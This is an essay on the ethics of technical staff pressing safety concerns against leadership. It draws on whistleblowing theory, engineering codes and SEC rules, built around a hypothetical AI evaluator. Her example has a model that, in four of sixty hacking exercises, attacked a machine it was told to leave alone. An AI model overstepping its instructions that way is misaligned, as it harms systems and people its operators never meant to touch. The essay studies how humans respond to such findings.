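# Whether technical staff have a duty to press safety concerns against the wishes of leadership

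## What it means to press a concern, and who might owe it

Technical staff are the employees whose job is to find out or judge facts about risk: intelligence officers, people who test systems, safety researchers and engineers. Leadership means the people with the authority to overrule them: managers, executives and the board in a company, or ministers and presidents in government. An employee presses a concern when she keeps arguing for it inside the organisation after a superior has objected or refused. Whether technical staff ever have a duty to do this, and how far it would extend, is an old question in professional ethics and employment law. In 2026 it also became a public question at the companies that build advanced AI.

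In a hypothetical case, an evaluator works at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. She tests what models can do, and what they tend to do, before and after release. A new model is due out on Monday. She has given it sixty hacking exercises on a closed network, and in four of them it attacked a machine that the instructions had told it to leave alone. She may have worded those exercises badly, or the model may do the same thing when customers use it. Four runs are too few to tell, so she asks her manager for two more weeks of testing before the release. He refuses, saying that the model passed every test company policy requires, that monitoring after release will catch anything odd, and that a rival is about to launch.

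He may be right. He has seen results from other teams that she has not, and he is responsible for costs outside her role. But she knows those four runs better than anyone else in the building.

### The steps open to her

There is a good deal of room between accepting the answer and calling a newspaper. In rough order, she can:

1. **State the concern.** She tells her manager what she found, what she cannot rule out and what she wants done. She has already done this once.
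2. **Repeat it in writing.** She sets out the four runs, the two possible explanations and the request, so that a record exists and the manager has to refuse something specific.
3. **Escalate.** She takes the concern past her manager to a higher or separate body inside the company, such as a director, a safety committee or the board.
4. **Refuse to sign or take part.** If the release needs her name on a test report, she withholds it, or she declines further work on the launch.
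5. **Resign**, with or without telling anyone why.
6. **Disclose externally.** She gives information about the concern to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public.

Writing the memo and escalating are both pressing in the strict sense, because they continue an argument inside the company after a refusal. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger in one's own organisation. It covers some escalation (internal whistleblowing) and most external disclosure (external whistleblowing). The term fits this case a little awkwardly, because nobody has broken a rule and she thinks only that there might be a danger and that two weeks would settle the question.

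The steps are ordered by how far they take the concern beyond her manager, and only loosely by how much she stands to lose. She may lose less by calling a regulator confidentially than by resigning. Any of the steps can bring retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or some other punishment for raising a concern. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three safety employees alleged retaliation after OpenAI fired them in autumn 2026, and that the company denied it.

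Even if she ought to write the memo, it does not follow that she ought to escalate, still less that she ought to call a journalist. The memo takes an hour and uses up some of her manager's goodwill. If she discloses externally, she may lose her job and her career, and she may break a promise of confidentiality that she made freely and for decent reasons (a description of how the model attacked the wrong machine could help someone attack other machines). She also needs stronger evidence to go public. Four odd runs out of sixty are plenty to justify a memo, but they are thin support for a public accusation that her employer is about to release something dangerous. And once she has escalated, somebody with more authority knows what she knows, which may reduce her responsibility. Each step therefore needs its own argument. The business ethicist Richard De George, for example, sets further conditions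 that must be met before external whistleblowing is obligatory rather than merely permissible.

The reverse inference also fails. A convincing argument that no employee has to wreck her career over a suspicion does not weaken the duty to write the memo. Disputes about a "duty to speak up" often go wrong because one side is defending a duty to write the memo while the other is arguing against a duty to hold a press conference.

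Going to a journalist is easier to defend if she has already tried every internal route and nobody has answered. If she goes before any director has heard of the four runs, she denies the company a chance to fix the problem quietly, and that counts against her even if the problem turns out to be real.

Much of the vocabulary for choices like hers comes from the economist Albert O. Hirschman, whose 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is about how customers, members and citizens respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008), a later dictionary entry, defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. His model of exit is the market, where an unhappy buyer can go to another shop without explaining why. In the book, loyalty is the attachment that makes people slower to leave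 and so gives voice more time to work.

On this scheme, the memo and the escalation are voice, and the resignation is exit. Refusing to sign is partly voice and partly exit, since she stays in the company but withdraws from one piece of its work. External disclosure is voice with a different audience. Hirschman did not treat exit and voice as mutually exclusive, and in a workplace they are not. She can resign and also send the board a letter, and a manager who believes she might resign may read her memo more carefully.

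Hirschman's account fits employment imperfectly, though. He generally treated exit as easy, except where loyalty was present, and voice as harder because complaining takes time and effort. That is roughly true of a customer switching brands of coffee. But an evaluator who leaves gives up her salary and her access to the model, the company loses the person who understood the four runs, and the release still goes ahead on Monday. Loyalty also means something different in an office, because Hirschman's loyal member stays and complains, while a manager who asks for loyalty usually wants the complaining to stop.

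### Duty, permission and acts beyond duty

Hirschman's terms describe what she can do. They do not settle whether she has to. For that, a separate set of distinctions is needed.

A staff member has a duty to take a step if it would be wrong not to take it. She has a permission if she does no wrong either way. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it goes beyond duty, meaning that it is good, perhaps admirable, but she does no wrong by leaving it undone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the modern discussion began in 1958, when J. O. Urmson objected to the traditional sorting of all acts into the obligatory, the permitted and the prohibited. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others fits none of these categories, because his act is far better than merely permitted, yet nobody could have blamed him for not doing it.

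A supererogatory act is good to do but not *wrong* not to do, a formula found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is better than another definition found there, "good to do but not bad not to do", because leaving a heroic act undone can have very bad results. If nobody falls on the grenade, it still goes off. The distinction between bad and wrong also applies to the evaluator. If she drops the matter and the model later attacks a company's servers, her silence had a bad result, but that alone does not show that she did wrong. Anyone who claims she did must show that, given what she knew when she decided not to take the further step, she owed it.

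A good act may go beyond duty because of the sacrifice it requires. Joel Feinberg included great sacrifice or risk in his account of supererogation, although philosophers still dispute whether every such act must involve sacrifice. Of the six steps, the memo is easier to count as a duty than external disclosure because it requires less sacrifice. But sacrifice cannot be the only test, because the job a person has accepted also matters. Firefighters have a duty to take risks for the public that passers-by do not, and an evaluator's job may likewise create duties that other people don't have.

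Two further ideas from the same literature suit this case better than a plain yes or no. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons describe acts that morality leads us to expect of people without making them duties, such as showing gratitude for a gift. Someone who fails to do them deserves blame, though she has violated no duty. A second, clearer message to the manager might be such an act. The other idea is Kant's imperfect duty, which is as binding as other duties but less specific, because it requires a person to adopt an end and leaves her some choice about how to serve it. On this view, perhaps she owes a serious attempt to show the four runs to somebody who can act on them. She may choose between a memo, a meeting and a word with the safety committee, but she must do at least one.

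Some people deny that any act goes beyond duty. Luther and Calvin did so because they believed no human being manages even what duty requires. A secular moral theory that always demands the act with the best consequences also leaves nothing beyond duty. Under such a theory, if going to the press would do the most good, the evaluator must do it, whatever happens to her career. Most people find that too harsh. They may also suspect that such a demanding rule would lead people to write fewer memos, since someone who expects a first memo to lead to unlimited obligations has a reason not to write it.

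Morality, the law and an employee's contract can each separately permit or forbid her to press a concern. A law that forbids her employer to punish her for calling a regulator makes the call safer but does not make it a duty.

### Asking for information and asking for restraint

When she asks for "two more weeks of testing before the release," she is making two requests. She wants to run more exercises, better worded, to find out why the model attacked the wrong machine, which is a request for information. She also wants the company to hold the release until she has the answer. This is a request for restraint, meaning that leadership should delay, limit or cancel something it intends to do. Her manager could grant either request alone. He could release the model on Monday and let her keep testing, or he could postpone the launch for two weeks and give her no computers to test with.

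When a technical employee presses for information, she claims that a question is open, that it matters and that she can answer it. These claims fall within her expertise, and leadership still makes the decision, with more information. When she presses for restraint, she claims that leadership should decide differently. To be right about that, she would need some view of how a delay would hurt the company, what rivals will do and what customers lose by waiting, and her manager knows more than she does about most of this. A duty to press for information should therefore be easier to establish than a duty to press for restraint.

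Real procedures include both requests for information and requests for restraint. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions. When OpenAI introduced that version, it said the group could recommend approving deployment, asking for further evaluation, or asking for stronger protections. Asking for further evaluation is a request for information, and asking for stronger protections is a request for restraint, at least when the model has to wait for them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August the company was preparing another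 version.

The two requests are harder to separate in practice than on paper. An evaluator who can always ask for one more test can postpone a release indefinitely without admitting that she opposes it. A test can also oblige a company to act if it has promised in advance to respond to certain results. The 2025 framework, for example, requires safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches its "High" level of capability, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical".

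In August 2026 OpenAI announced that preliminary evaluations of Astra, a model it had not yet released, were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused activities involving the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A manager who expects an inconclusive result like this has a motive to refuse the test, and an evaluator who privately wants a delay has a motive to request it, though both will describe the dispute as one about information.

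### Why these roles raise the question sharply

A frontier developer's evaluators build and run tests to judge how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards hold. This work continues throughout the model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, pairs internal use of a model with close monitoring and tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and pairs public release with protections against misuse.

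Some people who do such work are not employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from the same month, introduced assessors from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within. They can run into the same refusals, but the manager who refuses them does not decide whether they keep their jobs.

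Anyone in a company may notice a danger, so if technical staff in particular have a duty to press concerns, it must come from something about their position. The most obvious candidate is that their employer pays them to know what leadership may not want to hear. A minister keeps intelligence officers to tell him when the facts do not suit his plan, though when they do, he has a reason to regret hiring them. The evaluator with her four runs is in the same position as those officers. Few others in the company could have found the runs, and fewer still could explain what they might mean.

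If the evaluator drops her concern, she will also mislead the executives above her manager. Because her job is to check for problems, they will reasonably assume from her silence about Monday's release that she found nothing to worry about. They would not assume this if most other people, such as the receptionist, stayed silent.

But her job description also supports a narrower duty, under which she finds things out and leadership decides what to do about them. On that reading, she did her part when she told her manager about the four runs, and everything after his refusal is his responsibility. How convincing this is depends on whether the information reached the executive who decides on the release. If the executive has read about the four runs and wants to go ahead anyway, the division of labour has worked as designed, and she needs some further reason to keep arguing. If her manager never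 passed them on, the executive doesn't know there is a concern to consider.

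## The moral arguments for a duty

Philosophers who write about employees and danger mostly ask when an employee may, or must, go to the public. They write much less about raising concerns internally, so the arguments for a duty to press a concern inside a company have to be drawn from arguments about whistleblowing outside one. Four such arguments are relevant here, based on the harm itself, the employee's own part in it, what members of a profession owe each other, and the job the employee agreed to do.

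### Preventing harm

Someone who smells gas outside a stranger's door ought to knock, even though she has no special tie to the people inside. They may be in serious danger, she can help, and knocking takes almost no effort. The harm argument for speaking up at work has the same premises. The evaluator's model may do serious harm after Monday, telling the right person may prevent it, and writing a memo takes an hour.

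Richard De George worked out how far this reasoning goes when the next step is a public one. His 1981 article on engineers in large organisations took as its case the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the rule of thumb he arrived at. An employee may go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
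2. she has told her superiors about her concern; and
3. when they did not satisfy her, she exhausted the channels inside the corporation, up to and including the board.

She has a moral obligation to go public if, in addition:

4. she has documents that would persuade a reasonable and impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. she has strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

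Under these conditions, the evaluator is not yet permitted to call a journalist, let alone obliged to, because she has spoken to nobody above her manager. Any fair-minded observer who read the logs would agree that nobody knows why the model attacked the wrong machine, but might not agree that a release on Monday is wrong, and the fourth condition requires both. It is also unclear whether she meets the fifth condition, because the company might respond to a newspaper story by postponing the launch, or it might put out a statement and launch anyway.

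De George's second and third conditions describe how an employee would press a concern. She tells her superiors and, if they refuse to act, takes the matter up to the board. Strictly, though, he lists these as steps to take *before* going public, so an employee who doesn't want to go public could tell nobody and still break none of his rules.

That reading absurdly lets an engineer escape a heavy duty by neglecting a light one. Suppose he has proof that a product will kill people and strong evidence that publicity would save them. If he has also told his superiors and the board, he must go public. If he has kept quiet, the second and third conditions fail and he has no obligation. Anyone who accepts De George's reasons for the duty to go public must reject this result and hold that the engineer already had a duty to take the internal steps. He would have that duty even on weaker evidence,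 because he can write a memo without accusing anyone in public, and the people who read it can rerun the tests and produce the documents that the fourth condition requires.

The harm argument yields a duty to press safety concerns, even for an employee who will never call a newspaper. Its weakness is that it applies to everybody. A receptionist who learned of the four runs would have the same reason to mention them. Technical staff come under it more often only because they know more and people believe them.

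The argument is also about preventing harm, which most people treat as a weaker duty than not causing it. People accept larger sacrifices to avoid injuring someone than to rescue someone from a danger they did not create. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility* blurs the two duties when it suggests that an employee who fails to disclose might breach a natural duty not to cause harm to others. But if the model has a fault, neither the evaluator nor her silence created it. To hold her to the stronger duty, one has to show that she takes part in the harm.

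### Avoiding complicity

By the 1990s De George's account had become the standard one. Michael Davis, a philosopher who writes on engineering ethics, argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that it does not fit the whistleblowers we know about. He saw "a flood of exceptions" and sorted them into three paradoxes.

**The paradox of burden.** People ordinarily have a duty to prevent harm only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Whistleblowers often lose their jobs, and sometimes their careers and friends. If their duty came from preventing harm, they would almost never be obliged to go public, yet under the standard account they are whenever all five conditions hold.

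**The paradox of missing harm.** Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger. He is a model whistleblower, yet he testified to the presidential commission after the shuttle exploded, when he could no longer save the astronauts. At most, his testimony kept a false account out of the official record, and calling a false record a "harm" stretches the word to mean any moral wrong.

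The paradox of failure is that if whistleblowing is justified by preventing harm, it should prevent harm fairly often, but it mostly doesn't. Many whistleblowers can see beforehand that they will fail, so De George's fifth condition, which requires good reason to expect success, excuses nearly everyone from the duty.

Davis's replacement, the complicity theory, hardly mentions the consequences of speaking. An employee must reveal what she knows, to the public or to someone who can act for it, when:

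1. what she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation;
2. she belongs to it voluntarily;
3. she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
4. she believes that her own work will contribute to the wrong, more or less directly, if she does not reveal what she knows;
5. she has good grounds for both beliefs; and
6. both beliefs are true.

These conditions deal with all three paradoxes. A bookkeeper may not go on helping with a fraud to keep his job, so a duty to stay out of wrongdoing can demand sacrifices that a duty to rescue cannot. The theory requires a wrong but not a harm, so it covers Boisjoly. As Davis reads the case, Thiokol was misleading the commission, and Boisjoly's work would have helped it do so if he had kept quiet. An employee who speaks up has withdrawn her contribution to the wrong even if nobody listens.

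CIO Wiki's account of the theory points out the odd consequence that only people still inside a firm can blow the whistle on it. An evaluator who resigned on Friday and talked to a reporter on Saturday would not count as a whistleblower.

In *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) defends De George, arguing that all three paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the standard view or misreadings of its model cases, among them the Challenger disaster and the Pinto. It is easy to see how a defender could answer two of them. Davis grants that the standard view offers sufficient conditions for justified whistleblowing and does not claim to offer necessary ones, so Boisjoly's testimony can fail to meet them without refuting the view. And if whistleblowers rarely succeed, then De George's fifth condition is rarely met and going public is rarely obligatory, which De George can accept. The excerpted debate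 over research misconduct follows the same pattern.

 

*How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct?* reports that some of its authors thought reporting a colleague would achieve little and put them at serious risk. The article considers reporting in those circumstances praiseworthy but beyond what duty requires. Following the philosopher Christine Swanton, it also warns that people who overreach can do more harm than good.

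The paradox of burden is harder to dismiss. De George can say that a heavy sacrifice needs a near-certain benefit to balance it, and that his last two conditions supply one. But decent people still disagree about whether morality ever requires a person to give up a career for strangers, even when it would certainly work.

Kline also had a good objection of his own. Governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, although a disclosure can damage a company's reputation, destroy jobs and cost shareholders money. If the only purpose of whistleblowing were to spare the whistleblower complicity in wrongdoing, it is hard to see why everyone else should accept these harms. A public that wants to prevent greater harm has an obvious reason to accept them. But this explains why we should protect whistleblowers, while Davis was asking why a particular employee has to become one, so both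 can be right.

Whether the evaluator is complicit depends on what the company does with her work. Her manager says that the model passed every test company policy requires. If her sixty exercises are among those tests, her work now contributes to an assurance she no longer believes. It is much less clear that the company is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, since it may honestly think that monitoring after release is enough. But if it told customers that testing had found nothing unusual, she would have helped to deceive them, whether or not the model has a fault.

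She may also be able to end her contribution without going public, by correcting the test report, insisting that the four runs appear in it, or refusing to sign. Davis's fourth condition is no longer met once she has done enough inside the company that her work doesn't contribute to the wrong. The complicity theory therefore most strongly supports refusing to sign the release, a step that De George never lists.

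### Keeping an agreement with other professionals

Davis makes a second argument in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), which would bind an employee even if she had no part in any wrong. The article opens with the story of Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice-president who approved the Challenger launch after his boss asked him to think like a manager. Cleveland State University's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* reprints the story. Davis asked why an engineer in Lund's position should go on thinking like an engineer, and he thought the answer lay in what a code of ethics is.

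On his account, a code is an agreement among the members of a profession. They share an aim, which for engineers includes public safety, and each can serve it better if the others do too. An engineer who is alone in insisting on safety is in a weak position, because her employer can find a colleague who will approve the work. If all engineers hold to the same standard, the employer expects the next one to refuse as well and has less reason to pressure the first. Every engineer benefits from safer products and finds it easier to refuse. Anyone who takes those benefits by practising as an engineer owes it to the others, in fairness, to do her share. This holds even if she never formally agreed to the code, and she cannot excuse herself because she thinks an exception would be better in a particular case.

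This bears on the manager's third point, that a rival is about to launch. Suppose the rival also has an evaluator with a doubtful result, and her manager is warning her about Monday's release. If both women hold out, both models launch two weeks late and neither company falls behind. If only one holds out, her company falls behind and her refusal looks like a private scruple that hurt the company. If neither does, both models are released with the doubts unexamined. Each woman, reasoning alone, may decide to give way because her refusal cannot stop the other release. If they had an agreement and trusted each other to keep it, each could hold out without putting her company at a disadvantage.

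Davis's argument needs a working agreement, and AI evaluators may not have one. They come from machine learning, computer security, statistics and elsewhere, and nobody licenses them. If an evaluator has no idea what others would do in her position, she is not free-riding on anyone's restraint when she gives in to leadership. At most she has a reason to help set up such an agreement.

Cleveland State University's textbook offers a way around this problem. It holds that professional societies write down responsibilities that already exist, and that these apply even to practitioners who never joined. It says they arise because the public cannot check expert work. Someone crossing a bridge, for example, has to trust the engineers who designed it and those who inspect it. The evaluator fits this description well, since hardly any customer could have found the four runs. But this argument rests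 on expertise and trust, and leaves out the agreement that Davis thought essential.

Textbook writers sometimes move quickly from professional codes to whistleblowing. *Whistle-blowing and morality* sets out the usual argument: the engineer's duty to the public outranks her duty to her employer, so whistleblowing is mandatory. The article assumes that human lives matter more than obedience, but it questions this argument with good reason. Ranking two duties settles what to do when they conflict, but someone still has to show that they do. A manager may agree with an evaluator that safety comes first but disagree about whether the model is safe.

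### Doing the job she accepted

Even if she owes nothing to other evaluators and will have no part in any harm, her job is still to form her own judgement of the risk. If she drops the four runs to please her manager, the executives will take her silence as an all-clear. That would leave the company worse off than having no evaluator, because without one the executives would at least know that nobody had checked.

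D. Robert MacDougall's *Whistleblowing and the Bioethicist's Public Obligations* (2014) argues that in some jobs, whistleblowing does not involve the conflict people usually see in it, between loyalty to an employer and loyalty to the public. A civil servant's employer is the public, so she has only one party to be loyal to. Bioethicists, who advise hospitals and companies on moral questions in medicine and research, often have private employers. But MacDougall holds that, like civil servants, they have no obligation in their work to defer to private interests. In his view, they have a special duty to speak up because they lack the excuse other private employees have, not because they must be better people than everyone else.

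This argument partly applies to an evaluator. If she let her manager's launch date shape her view of the four runs, she would be bad at her job, just as a bioethicist would be if they approved whatever the hospital found convenient. But the company may answer that it hired her to give it independent advice in private, and her judgement can be independent without being public. This answer is weaker from a company that publicly cites its evaluators as a protection for customers.

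The argument for raising a concern inside the company doesn't depend on who the evaluator's real client is. Her contract is with the company, and her manager is only one of its employees. He has a launch to deliver on Monday, and his interest in it may differ from the company's. Similarly, a night watchman whose supervisor tells him to ignore a smell of smoke still works for the owner of the warehouse. The evaluator therefore has reason to take the runs to a director out of loyalty to both the public and her employer.

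Once the director has read the memo and decided to go ahead, the staff member's role gives her a reason to raise the concern again only if she finds a fifth run or the director has plainly misread the first four. It gives her less ground to demand that the company wait, unless the company also asked her to recommend for or against release.

### Disloyalty, accusation and the duties of an office

All four arguments have to overcome reasons for keeping quiet, and those reasons grow as an employee moves through the steps. In *The Morality of Whistle-Blowing*, the philosopher Sissela Bok finds three elements in whistleblowing: dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. The whistleblower disagrees publicly with the people in charge, so she needs to have her facts right. She breaches loyalty to her own colleagues, so she needs to have tried the alternatives first. She also holds particular people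 responsible, so she owes them fairness.

The evaluator's memo is almost entirely dissent, because she is disagreeing directly with her manager about a matter he employs her to examine. If she escalates to the director, she also mildly accuses her manager, since the director may wonder why the manager did not mention the runs himself. If she calls a reporter, all three elements are fully present.

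The weight of the second and third elements depends partly on how the organisation works. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola argue that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent may deserve praise but is not a duty, and that it becomes one when it is part of an organisation's practices of public accountability, the routines by which officeholders answer for what they do.

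*Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola 2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes views that treat whistleblowing as an extraordinary last resort from views that treat it as an ordinary duty, and finds a use for both. Bocchiola and Ceva's later article, *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within*, describes the ordinary kind as part of an ethics of office, in which people who hold an office share responsibility for helping the institution examine and correct itself.

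If the evaluator's company has a safety committee that takes reports from anyone, then on this view she is using the committee as the company intended when she writes to it, and doing so isn't heroic. A routine report is also less disloyal and less accusatory than a surprise one, because the manager already knew that his decisions could go to the committee.

The theory is less convincing where no such committee exists. If the duty depends on the practice, leadership could relieve everyone of it by never creating a committee. Ceva and Bocchiola could answer that officeholders must then help to create one, but a junior evaluator has little power to do so, and it seems wrong to hold her to the same standard as a board member. Routine reporting may also make colleagues distrust each other, though this worry is more serious for reports about a person's misconduct than for reports about a machine.

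### When the harm is uncertain

De George wrote about harm that a product *will* do, and TU Delft teaches a longer version of his conditions that keeps the word. The evaluator cannot say that the product will do harm, because she has four runs and two possible explanations for the results, one of which is that she wrote bad instructions.

American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses this protection in the context of a possible government-led project to build artificial general intelligence. A contractor might struggle to prove such a danger from AI, because its nature and timing are hard to determine in advance and experts disagree about the risks. The paper points to a proposal that would protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would lower the probability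 of a catastrophe.

That proposal is about protection, and as a test of *duty* it would be far too broad, since almost any disclosure might lower some risk slightly. The harm argument needs the costs as well. Some invented numbers show how they matter. Let the chance that the fault is real be one in ten, and let a real fault do $2 million of damage. If the memo has a one-in-twenty chance of getting the fault found and fixed, it prevents on average

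0.1 × 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $10,000

of damage, in return for an hour's work and some goodwill. She should write it. Now let a two-week delay cost the company and its customers $20 million, and assume generously that it would certainly lead to a repair. It would prevent on average 0.1 × $2,000,000 = $200,000 of damage, so on these numbers the company should not wait. If a real fault could do $1 billion of damage, the same delay would prevent $100 million on average and would be well worth its cost.

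The memo is worth writing in both cases, but the case for delay depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, and she can learn very little about that from four runs on a closed network. Uncertainty therefore barely weakens the harm argument for pressing for information, but it makes the argument for pressing for restraint depend on facts she may not have. It weakens the case for external disclosure even more, because false alarms also do damage, and because when many employees each decide alone whether to go public, the most alarmed of them decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

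The complicity argument is weaker. Davis's sixth condition requires that her beliefs about the wrongdoing be true, so she may have no duty if she merely worded the exercises badly, and she will not find out until after Monday. Davis could reply that a reckless release is wrong even if it causes no harm, as drunk driving is wrong on an empty road. But she and her manager disagree about whether the release is reckless.

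An agreement among evaluators would be most useful in doubtful cases, where a manager can most easily find somebody else to sign, but only if its terms covered doubt as well as known danger. The argument from her job already covers doubt. Companies employ evaluators to assess unclear results, like four runs out of sixty, rather than to report faults that everyone can see. She therefore owes the company her finding even when it is "I can't yet tell."

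### When her own work does not contribute

Suppose instead that she ran the sixty exercises as a side project, and the company approved the model for release based only on another team's results. Suppose too that an engineer who maintains the payroll software sees her logs over lunch.

Davis's complicity theory gives neither of them a duty, because neither one's work contributes to whatever the company is doing wrong. Many people will find that too lenient on the evaluator. *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* offers a theory that could give her a duty. In its central example, Benedict sits on the board of a corporation that he knows is doing something seriously wrong, but he says nothing to the other directors, regulators or the media. He seems complicit even if his silence causes nothing and he doesn't intend to help. The paper's explanation is that people have duties concerning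 each other's deliberation, and that someone who fails in such a duty about another person's wrongful act becomes complicit in that act. Benedict has a duty to speak because he sits on the board.

The theory alone does not help with uncertain harm, because it makes complicity depend on an actual wrong. But the paper also defends a duty of "due care" about what other people believe, which does help. Under this duty, we should take reasonable care that our conduct, including what we leave out, does not create or confirm false beliefs. If the executives know about the evaluator's side project, she owes them a correction, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

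This theory leaves open, by design, how strong our duties about other people's deliberation are and where they come from. It explains why Benedict is complicit *if* he had a duty to speak. To show that the evaluator had such a duty, we still need to appeal to her job, the harm, or leadership's reliance on her.

Only the argument from harm still applies to the payroll engineer. Nobody hired him to judge models, and nobody will infer anything from his silence. If he is an engineer in Davis's sense, he may be party to an agreement about public safety, but he is badly placed to judge whether the runs mean anything. He can, however, take a minute or so to ask the evaluator whether she has told anyone. If she says she told her manager and then didn't pursue it, he ought to urge her to write the memo.

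## What professional codes and laws require, and what they only protect

A licensed engineer in Texas who sees a practice that might endanger the public must notify the people involved. If she judges that the risk remains unresolved, she must report any gross negligence, misconduct or illegal conduct to the licensing board or to the civil or criminal authorities. No such rule applies to the evaluator with her four runs. The laws written for people in her job forbid her employer to punish her for reporting certain dangers to certain people, but they don't require her to report anything.

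### Codes of ethics for engineers and programmers

Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), quoted the Texas rule in a 2014 column about when engineers must blow the whistle. Professional societies also write codes of ethics for their members. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has the clause that fits the evaluator best, because it covers engineers who have been overruled. If someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineers "shall notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate".

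In 2014, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) code required members who had reason to believe that someone was endangering the public to "present such information to the proper authority in writing". The 2020 rewrite kept a duty to report misconduct to the authorities when public safety requires it. Members of the IEEE, the society of electrical and electronics engineers, pledge to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose members include many AI researchers, requires them to "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm". Under the ACM code, whistleblowing "may be necessary" if leaders then do nothing, though careless reports can also cause harm.

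Under the ACM code, four odd runs out of sixty surely count as signs of risk, and the evaluator met her duty to report them when she told her manager. The code's wording is weaker after his refusal, when further action only "may be necessary." The NSPE duty stays firm after a refusal, but it applies only where life or property is in danger, which she can't yet establish. An IEEE member needs less evidence, because a factor that *might* endanger the public is enough, but the clause doesn't specify whom to tell. NSPE's "such other authority as may be appropriate" doesn't help her much either. For an unsafe building, that would be the city's building department, which can order people out, but she would struggle to find an office able to examine an unreleased AI model before Monday.

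Each society's code binds only its members, who joined voluntarily. A society can reprimand, suspend or expel a member who breaks its code, but it cannot stop her from working. A state licensing board can, because a civil engineer who loses her licence may no longer approve designs for the public. But most American states let engineers who work for manufacturers practise without a licence, so the boards cannot discipline many of the people who design cars or electronics.

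Engineers also disagree about how much their own codes require. Hoke's column describes a hypothetical ASCE member who found that a client was breaking waste-disposal laws, told the client, and then kept quiet because she had signed a confidentiality agreement. An earlier column had concluded that if her silence furthered a public hazard, she had probably broken the code. Paul Cella, a fellow of the society, wrote in to object that she had done her duty by telling the company what it didn't want to hear, and that complying with the law was the company's responsibility. The evaluator's manager could make the same argument. Hoke sided with the code, but her advice on when to go outside the organisation is close to De George's conditions.

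A member can also face a complaint for speaking out. The one real complaint Hoke discusses was against an engineer who told a public hearing about a "toxic sea of sludge" in coastal waters. The society's conduct committee cleared him but criticised his language and his failure to make clear the limits of his expertise.

### The reporting rule for securities lawyers

American lawyers who do securities work have a much more exact duty. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to set minimum standards for lawyers who practise before it. The resulting rule, Part 205 of Title 17 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect in 2003. It covers both in-house and outside lawyers, and under it their client is the company, not the executives who instruct them.

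For a lawyer who finds something wrong, it works like this:

1. She becomes aware of evidence that the company, or someone acting for it, has materially broken a securities law, breached a fiduciary duty (a duty to act in someone else's interests) or committed a similar violation, or is about to. The evidence must be credible, and strong enough that a prudent and competent lawyer would be unreasonable not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely.
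2. She reports it at once to the chief legal officer, or to the chief legal officer and the chief executive together. A junior lawyer may tell her supervising lawyer instead, and the duty then passes to him.
3. The chief legal officer looks into it. Unless he reasonably concludes that there is no violation, he must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately. Either way, he must tell her the outcome.
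4. Unless she reasonably believes that she has had an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must go to the board's audit committee. If the company has none, she goes to a committee of independent directors or to the full board. She may skip the officers if telling them would be futile.
5. If she still doesn't think the company has responded appropriately, she must explain why to the officers and directors she reported to.

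Her duty ends there. She may give the SEC confidential information without the company's consent, for example to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial harm, but she doesn't have to. In 2002 the SEC proposed making some lawyers resign and notify the agency when a company failed to respond. Many lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them, and the SEC never adopted the proposal.

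Part 205 therefore requires a lawyer to press a concern inside the company but lets her decide whether to disclose it outside, which roughly matches the conclusion of the moral arguments. The rule also specifies details that the engineering codes leave open, such as whom she tells first and what counts as an appropriate response. That response can be a reasonable finding that nothing is wrong, so she can't keep the matter open merely because she would have decided differently.

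A lawyer who breaks the rule risks a fine, a censure or a ban from practising before the SEC. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, and it rarely has. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, complained about this in a 2022 speech.

The rule would not cover the evaluator's case as written, because it applies only when someone has probably broken the law, and no law requires her manager to run the test he refused. A version for AI would need a different trigger, such as a test result that the developer can't explain, and its drafters would have to decide whether four runs out of sixty are enough to meet it.

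### Whether AI researchers belong to a profession

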